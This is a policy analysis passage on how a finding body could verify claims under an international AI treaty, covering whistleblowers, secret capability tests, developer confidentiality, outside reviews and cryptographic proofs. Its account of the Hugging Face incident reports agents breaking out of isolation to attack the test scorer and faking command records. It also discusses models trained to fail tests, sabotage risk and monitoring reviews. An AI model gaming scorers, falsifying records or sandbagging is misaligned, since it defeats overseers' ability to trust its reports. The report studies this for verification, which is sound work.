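Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would protect anyone who in good faith gave the treaty organisation or a member state credible information about a violation, along with relatives and associates at risk. Members would have to prevent retaliation, treat as void any secrecy contract that forbids such reports, and offer asylum and safe travel. Two US laws are precedents for the asylum provision. One from 1949 let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and one from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Scher and colleagues think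 the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement before whistleblowing about AI clearly counts as grounds for asylum.

The draft contradicts itself on anonymity. It allows the organisation to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but its rule on sharing everything with the United States and China makes no exception for whistleblowers. An engineer in either country who reported a secret government project would have to expect her own government to read her report. A workable version would exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, at least when they accuse one of those two countries.

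The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes the same for AI researchers, with interviews possibly overseen by the researcher's home country to prevent misconduct. The overseer would then hear anything the researcher said against that country. Baker and colleagues' plan is better suited to a frightened witness. Developers would regularly send many relevant employees, one at a time, to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody outside could tell who had reported something.

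During a visit, an employee could also check her employer's claims against what she knew. The company would load its declarations onto a computer, and representatives of both sides would supervise her without being able to see the screen. She could then tell the inspectors if a declared test had not happened, without their having to read the company's secrets. The two sides would agree in advance on which questions the inspectors could ask, to prevent them from using the visits to collect commercial secrets. The plan depends on the accused country's cooperation, and a state running a secret project could leave the important people off the list. Baker and colleagues reply that anyone sent in their place could report the deception.

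The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. A whistleblower scheme for AI could do the same, but rewards also attract people who make up stories. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators have independently confirmed the claim. That works for money but not for asylum, which should depend on the danger a witness faces and not on how useful her account is, because a witness in danger can't wait for the investigation to finish. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. A bad result might justify more questions, but the body making the finding should not treat it as proof of a lie.

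### When two witnesses are really one

Suppose the finding body already has the former employee's account and receives a similar one from a second person through an anonymous channel. As with A's intelligence report, the body starts with a 10 percent probability that B's model has crossed the trigger. Each witness would make the claim 50 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false, so each account has a likelihood ratio of 5.

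In 1,000 such cases, the model would have crossed the trigger in 100. The first witness would make the claim in 50 of those 100 cases and in 90 of the other 900, so 50 of the 140 claims, or about 36 percent, would be right. If the second witness had separate knowledge, both would make the claim in 25 of the 100 true cases and 9 of the 900 false ones. The probability that the claim is right would then rise to 25 in 34, or about 74 percent.

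If the second witness only repeats what the first one told him, the probability stays at 36 percent. Whether the two statements make the claim more likely true than false therefore depends on where the second witness got his information.

The body will often be unsure whether the second account is independent or repeats the first. The table shows what happens if the body allows for some chance of repetition.

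| Chance that the second witness repeats the first | Probability that the trigger was crossed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 36% |

Even a 10 percent chance that a second witness copied the first reduces the value of the second witness's testimony by almost a third. Two independent witnesses rarely make the same false claim, so when two witnesses do, copying is often the explanation.

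Anonymity makes copying hard to detect. Two unsigned reports could come from one person, from two friends, or from two strangers who read the same mistaken memo. Published sources pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Two obituaries of Pasechnik, Wright's *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) and The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, open in almost identical words, so a reader would be wrong to count them as two confirmations. Scher suggests that companies could submit statements of compliance signed by five or more employees from different divisions, but all of the signers might be relying on one manager's assurance.

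An interviewer cleared to know both witnesses' names could check whether their accounts are independent without revealing the names to the rest of the finding body. She would question the witnesses separately and ask each how he knew, when he first heard the claim and whom he had discussed it with. She would also ask for details that someone in the room would remember but someone who heard about it later probably wouldn't, such as which version of the model failed first. Shared mistakes would be especially useful, because two witnesses could know the correct date independently, but if both give the same wrong date, one probably got it from the other or both got it from the same document. She would also ask what A's officers had shown them and compare their answers with A's intercepted report.

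The interviewer could then tell the body, without naming anyone, whether the two accounts rest on separate first-hand knowledge or both come from one person. Even that could be risky, because telling State B that two of the six people at a meeting had spoken would give it a short list of possible sources. She might have to give the full answer to the body and tell State B only that she had tested whether the accounts were independent.

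## Test results too dangerous to publish

State A's third piece of evidence is the test whose transcript it will not release. Unlike an informant's memory, a test can be repeated by another laboratory if it knows what the first one did.

### The parts of a test result

| Part | Danger in publishing it | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: the model did or did not reach the trigger | Usually low, though it tells thieves which model is worth stealing | Knowing what the testers concluded |
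| Score: how often people succeeded with the model and without it | Low | Judging the size of the effect and how much of it could be chance |
| Task descriptions | Moderate to high, since they can show which steps are hardest | Judging whether the test measured the danger that the agreement names |
| Method of eliciting the behaviour: instructions, tools, ways around the safeguards | High while other people can use the model | Repeating the test; seeing how much the testers helped |
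| Model outputs | Highest, because they can be useful to someone who has no access to the model | Checking that the model's answers were correct |

The tasks, methods and outputs are the most dangerous parts of a test to publish, and a critic needs all of them to check the result fully. But testers can usually publish much more than a verdict and a score, including the number of attempts, the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, who marked the answers and the pass mark they agreed in advance. Readers also need to know how people did without the model, because a 90 percent success rate means little if those people managed 85 percent.

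Some test results also become less dangerous to publish over time. A full record of a hacking test may be safe to release within months, once users have fixed the flaws it describes. No such fix exists for a method of making a pathogen, so a finding body might have to keep a record containing one secret indefinitely.

A case from December 2026 shows the problem with publishing a conclusion without the evidence. Three American cyber authorities, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption.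 A day later, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts as saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The authorities had good reason to withhold the discoveries, but readers could not tell how worried to be.

### The classified American benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not deal with biology, so it would not cover a claim like State A's.

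The order does not make entirely clear who sets the threshold and who decides whether a model meets it. After describing the benchmark and the threshold, it gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it, without specifying who decides. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) interprets the order as giving the director the final say on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both powers.

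Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later still. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

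The White House completed the detailed framework by the start of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participants when he discussed the programme in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

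There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secret tasks are also harder to game. If tasks are published, developers can train a model on them to raise its score, or train it to fail them so that it stays below a treaty's trigger. Keeping tests secret doesn't require an intelligence agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, opened a programme in July that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

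A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds, arguing that the tests give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may justify secrecy for the United States, but it would not for a finding body, because other states would have cause to suspect a tester that hid its results to preserve a military advantage.

The main criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when one agency does both, no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors. If the benchmark's tasks were too easy, for example, the people who chose them would have to notice it themselves. The federation wants federally funded research centres to assess the models, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies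 would still make the final decision. This would make the assessment more independent of the companies. But the Defense Department already has these centres under contract, so the assessment would hardly be more independent of the government, and State B would probably see little difference.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, suggests publishing the thresholds and keeping only the methods secret. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its own assessment methods classified. A finding body would need to publish at least its thresholds, since states are unlikely to accept a duty to stop training at a level they can't see. A published trigger such as "substantial help to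 a novice" would still need interpreting, though, unlike a key length, which a company can check in its own product.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026 the US government also had a civilian tester that published its findings, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had run more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, and its agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

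Days after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times ran the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

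The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research in November. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will alter or soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. In October, the centre did still issue guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

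Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses discovered by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to suspend it, but the tests apparently had little effect on that decision. If a tester publishes regularly, outsiders can compare its verdicts with what later happened and learn how far to trust it. CAISI can no longer build such a record, so anyone asked to accept one of its secret findings will have less evidence of its reliability.

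### Results published without the dangerous parts

Researchers have managed to publish useful results on dangerous capabilities. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, and it published the results in 2026. The participants attempted tasks that stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

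Those rates correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. From these counts, a reader can roughly calculate that the true effect of AI could be anything from lowering the completion rate by 9 percentage points to raising it by 6. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for later ones. A reader can find all these limits without seeing any of the participants' conversations with the models, but has to trust that the researchers assigned people fairly, marked them honestly and chose tasks that resemble the real work.

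AISI often gives its results as rates. In April 2026 it reported testing a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated company network where a complete takeover required 32 steps. The model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI warned that the simulation lacked active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

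A reader can calculate that 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. They can also compare Mythos with earlier models on the same network, which is probably the most informative use of the figures. But outsiders cannot check whether the network's weak points were realistic, or rerun the test without access to the model.

Developers also publish verdicts in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, though it did not claim that the model definitely had. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

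Outsiders can compare such a verdict with the developer's published definition of the threshold and test whether the promised safeguards work, but they usually can't check the underlying tests. The developer also has the same double role that critics object to at the NSA. A finding body should be careful about treating a precautionary verdict as an admission. "We cannot rule it out" is a sensible reason to add safeguards, which cost a company relatively little, but a weak reason to order the company to stop training. If regulators treated these statements as admissions, developers would soon stop making them.

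### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams.

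That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication. It also wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

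No one managed to set up such a system. The World Health Organization brought 22 experts together in Geneva in February 2012, and they could not quickly settle who would hold the full papers, who could see them or on what conditions. Fouchier had worked with a strain from Indonesia, and restricting the results could have offended the countries whose samples flu researchers depended on. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

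At the end of March the board examined revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions showed that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many had feared. Members also gave more weight to the argument that health officials could use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains in the wild. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

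The board had better information the second time, so its change of mind doesn't prove that the first advice was wrong. But redaction was always going to be difficult, because the details that could help an attacker were also the ones that surveillance laboratories wanted. The work was also no longer fully secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and the journals' reviewers had read the papers.

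A finding body would have an easier task in some ways. Hundreds of laboratories might have had a claim to see the bird flu papers, while a few dozen people could be enough to examine State A's transcript. The officials in 2012 were also trying to invent an access system in a few weeks, during a public quarrel. An agreement on AI could specify who would hold hazardous results, and on what conditions others could see them, before the first case arose.

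### Repeating the test in a second laboratory

If a finding body can't publish a test, it can ask another cleared laboratory to repeat it. The second laboratory could rerun the original test, which would expose invented or badly recorded results but would also reproduce any fault in the test, such as an instruction that revealed part of the answer. Alternatively, it could design its own test from the wording of the trigger. Agreement between two separately designed tests would be much stronger evidence, but if they disagreed, the body would have to work out which test was faulty.

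The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has at least two approved laboratories examine each sample it sends away for analysis. To stay approved, laboratories must regularly pass tests in which they identify chemicals that the organisers have hidden. A finding body could similarly send laboratories several models after secretly training one of them in a harmless but unusual skill. A laboratory that missed it would be a poor choice for proving that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

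In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified a nerve agent and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check. Its inspectors took their own samples, and in April it announced that its laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification. It put the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report, which went to member states, including Russia. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance. The OPCW explained that this substance came from a control sample included to check the laboratories' work. The independent tests had convinced most governments without a public description of the chemical, but Russia could still use a detail of the secret procedure to cast doubt on the result.

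Chance also affects whether a second laboratory can repeat an AI test result. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, a laboratory that makes ten attempts will see no success about 60 percent of the time. It would need 45 attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one. A second laboratory that finds nothing has therefore not refuted the first unless it made enough attempts, and the finding body should set the number beforehand.

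The second laboratory also needs access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing Politico, that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. AISI had skilled staff and long-standing arrangements with both companies, but these did not entitle it to the models. An agreement that relied on replication would have to require developers to provide access.

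Choosing the laboratory is also difficult. B would distrust a laboratory run by A's close ally, and a laboratory in B would have an incentive to make little effort and find nothing. Experts from both states could instead watch the same run. The outputs would give B little beyond what it could already get from its own model, so the risk of misuse would grow only slightly. Revealing A's method is riskier, because B's company could use it to train the model to fail that test while leaving the underlying ability intact. The finding body should therefore obtain a fixed copy of the model before A reveals how it ran the test.

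## Developers' confidential data

State B's company owns the records that could settle the case, and a halt would hurt it more than any other party. If its model has crossed the trigger, the company will want to hand over whatever looks harmless and call the rest a trade secret. It might do the same if the model has not crossed the trigger, because the records do contain trade secrets that rivals would pay a great deal for.

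### What the finding body would ask for

| Evidence | What it could show | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the model can do the task, including without safeguards or after further training | Theft of the product itself, since a copy runs on anyone's chips |
| Supervised use of the model | Whether it can do the task under the methods the company allows | Exposure of unreleased abilities and weak safeguards |
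| Training records: data, code and computing logs | Whether the company trained a second model, or trained this one to fail tests | A recipe for rivals; lawsuits over the data |
| Internal test logs | Every attempt, including those missing from the company's summaries | Leaks of dangerous outputs; proof that it knew of a problem |
| Unreleased results | What the company knew, and when | Early notice of its plans to competitors and investors |

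Baker and colleagues write that to check a rule about AI, a verifier has to identify which models, data and code a developer used and then test them. A thief would also want those models, data and code. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

The weights may be easier to protect than the logs. Examiners can test a model on the company's premises, perhaps inside a secure enclave (a protected part of a processor), without holding a copy of it. But someone has to read the logs, and their contents can hurt the company in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to withhold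 its logs even if its model is well below the trigger.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies had similar worries about foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex on confidentiality that requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to request only the information it needs. States can label the information they provide as confidential, and only staff who need it may see it. A special commission can hear disputes about leaks, but under the annex the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its own staff. An AI company would find that hard to accept, since it could lose its main asset through a single leak of its weights.

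The convention also lets one state demand a challenge inspection of a site in another. Under managed access, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover.

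Random selection would suit test logs well. If 5 percent of a company's logs contained incriminating results, inspectors who read 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The method works only if the company has not already removed the incriminating ones.

Limiting the analysis would be harder. A chemist can look for listed substances and ignore everything else in a sample, but nobody has a full list of the instructions that might draw out a dangerous ability. To test a model properly, testers may need to know how the company trained it. Managed access is also largely untested in hostile cases, because no state requested a challenge inspection in at least the convention's first 25 years.

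### Refusals at the World Trade Organization

World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes over subsidies often depend on private companies' records, which the accused government may not want to release. WTO panels have adopted special procedures for business confidential information. In the disputes over Airbus and Boeing, approved people could read the most sensitive material only at secure sites. These people included representatives of the opposing side, so this was not closed material. The published rulings left out the confidential figures.

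If a party refuses to provide evidence, a panel may draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have hurt that party. In a case that Brazil brought over Canadian aircraft subsidies, Canada withheld details of the financing for one airline's purchase. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in August 1999 that members have a duty to answer a panel's requests and that panels may draw adverse inferences. The panel had chosen not to, and the Appellate Body did not overturn that choice, though it said it might well have decided differently. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, panels in some cases "should" draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate in gathering information.

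A company's refusal to share data is weaker evidence that its model has crossed the trigger if many companies under the trigger would also refuse. Suppose the finding body starts with a 10 percent probability that B's model has crossed the trigger, and asks for the company's test logs. Suppose also that 90 percent of companies over the trigger would refuse, and that 30 percent of those under it would refuse because they fear leaks. In 1,000 such cases, 90 of the 100 companies over the trigger would refuse, as would 270 of the 900 under it. Only 90 of the 360 refusals would come from companies over the trigger, so a refusal would raise the probability from 10 percent to 25 percent.

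If the body protected secrets well enough to cut refusals among companies under the trigger to 5 percent, there would be 45 innocent refusals instead of 270, and a refusal would raise the probability to 67 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a body that wants to draw adverse inferences should first offer good protection. It should also find out who is refusing, because B's government may be blocking a company that wants to clear its name, or may lack the legal power to make the company cooperate.

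### The European Union's power to demand information

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to fine a company that withholds them or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access to the source code.

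The act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, ask only for strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. The act does not mention sharing it with an international body, so a finding body would probably need its own agreement with the EU.

The Commission's power depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe, and the act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The act may therefore not cover a model that a company has kept for internal use, which could be the kind that worries State A most.

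### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders read documents that the public sees only in part. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work or otherwise help cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on a draft of an internal Anthropic review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. For its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also interviewed key employees.

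Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR said one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security as a reason for the public safety redaction. It judged that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the redacted material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

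The five redactions were only part of what the public could not see. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such private answers in its report. A finding body that examined only the redacted passages would have missed these answers.

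METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but criticised Anthropic's reasoning, including its evidence about the model's capability. Anthropic argued that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to its tools. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could. Three had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A finding body should ask for the original answers as well as the final count.

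Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft review, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and METR reworded only one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. In a May review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review and explained the differences, so readers can see how the developer's replies changed the reviewers' minds.

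### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

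The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read the agents' messages, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. The seven questions it agreed with them did not cover whether its safeguards worked or how far the intrusion had spread.

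OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they thought they had records of a little over 90 percent of that activity. A finding body could check a company's files the same way if it had two sets of records and the company had not edited both.

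Even complete records may be wrong. At least 96 transcripts showed agents faking the record of a command they had run. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing fakes. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

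OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, but they stood by their findings.

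OpenAI published its own report and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other on every point.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text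 of reports.

Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. By mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, the subject closest to the claim against B's company, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

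OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will help its researchers examine and debug models. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). A critic told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

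In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of Altman's promise, mainly because nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That criticism seems right. The projects may produce good research, but an evaluator with a narrow question and a list of approved interviewees is unlikely to come across a hidden test result.

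Employees may also be afraid to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

### Who can publish, and who chooses and pays

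Before relying on an outside review, a finding body should ask who chose and paid the reviewers, and whether they could publish their disagreements with the developer. Freedom to publish has varied widely, even for the same reviewer. The strictest terms applied to a pilot study of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, described in Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

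| Review | What the developer could keep out | What the reviewers could say about the omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anything, up to the whole review | Whether Anthropic had made redactions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
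| METR inside Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether the redactions were justified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff remarks that Apollo cannot confirm | How the omissions affect its conclusions |

A right of veto matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't know how many critical reviews a company has stopped. METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for a finding body. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Readers would at least learn that the two sides disagreed.

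The developer chose the reviewers in every case. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Anthropic will pay Faculty to evaluate it, and Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, which is already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such overlaps.

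A finding body could choose the examiners itself and pay them from its members' contributions. B's company could still ask the examiners to remove a trade secret from their report, but they would not have to worry about whether the company would invite them back.

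## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of a test result

No matter how the finding body chooses its examiners, other governments still have to take the examiners' word for the score. Cryptography and specialised chips could let those governments check part of it themselves, without the company handing over its model's weights or the testers publishing dangerous tasks.

### The statement to be proved

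A proof needs an exact statement, which here would be that the model with commitment c, when run under program P on the hidden test set with commitment d, scored at least t.

A commitment is a short code that fixes a file without revealing it. The company makes one by running its model's weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a code, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the whole code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code. Testers would add random characters to their file of test tasks before hashing it, because otherwise someone who guessed the tasks could confirm the guess by hashing it.

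For State A's claim against State B's company, the steps would be:

1. Before it sees any tasks, the company sends the finding body c, which fixes its weights. It can't later swap in a weaker model without changing the code.
2. A's testers send d, which fixes their tasks and the correct answers. They can't later drop the tasks that the model fails.
3. Both sides approve P, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools, collects its answers and marks them.
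4. The finding body sets the pass mark, t.
5. Someone runs P and produces a proof that the run used the files behind c and d and that the score was at least t.

Commitments could also settle whether A tested an altered copy of the model. If the company had registered c before the dispute and A's testers held the weights, the finding body could compare c with the code for A's copy.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

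A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard example has a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind checker who doubts that they differ. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks if he did. Someone who sees the colours can always tell, but a bluffer will be right only half the time and has about a one in a thousand chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. The checker never learns which ball is red.

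To prove a test result, the prover turns the model's computation into a huge set of equations, then proves that it knows secret weights that satisfy the equations and match c. The checker has to trust the mathematics, the software and, in some systems, a one-off setup, but not the prover or its computers. Anyone who kept the setup's secret values could forge proofs, so many people usually contribute to it, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes their part.

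The proof hides the secrets from the checker but not from the prover, so if the company produces the proof, it has to see A's tasks. It can't cheat on this test, because c has already fixed the weights, but it could train its next model on the tasks.

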